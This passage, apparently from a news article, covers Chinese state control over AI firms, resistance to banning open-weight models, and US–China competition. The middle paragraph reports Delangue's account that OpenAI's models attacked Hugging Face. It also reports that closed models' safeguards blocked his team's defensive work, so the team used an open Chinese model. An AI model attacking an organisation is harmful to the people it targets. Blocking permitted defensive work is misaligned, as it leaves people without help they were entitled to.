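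In China the state's control is less in doubt. Segal writes that the party and the technology companies do not always have the same interests, but that the party sets the long-term strategy. Chinese developers must register AI services offered to the public with regulators, and in 2020 the authorities halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could probably order Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu to stop publishing weights, though it would give up some foreign influence.

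Some companies outside China would also object to a ban on open weights. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, told the Security Council that OpenAI's models had attacked his company that summer. His team turned to closed American models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue considers it more dangerous for a few companies and countries to control AI than for models to be open. A ban would therefore face resistance in the United States even if Beijing agreed to it.

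Ferguson expects an agreement between the superpowers to also ease the race among American companies. It would remove one of Amodei's reasons for not stopping, the fear that an authoritarian state would develop the technology first. Anthropic would still have to worry about OpenAI and Google, and only the US government could make all three slow down together.
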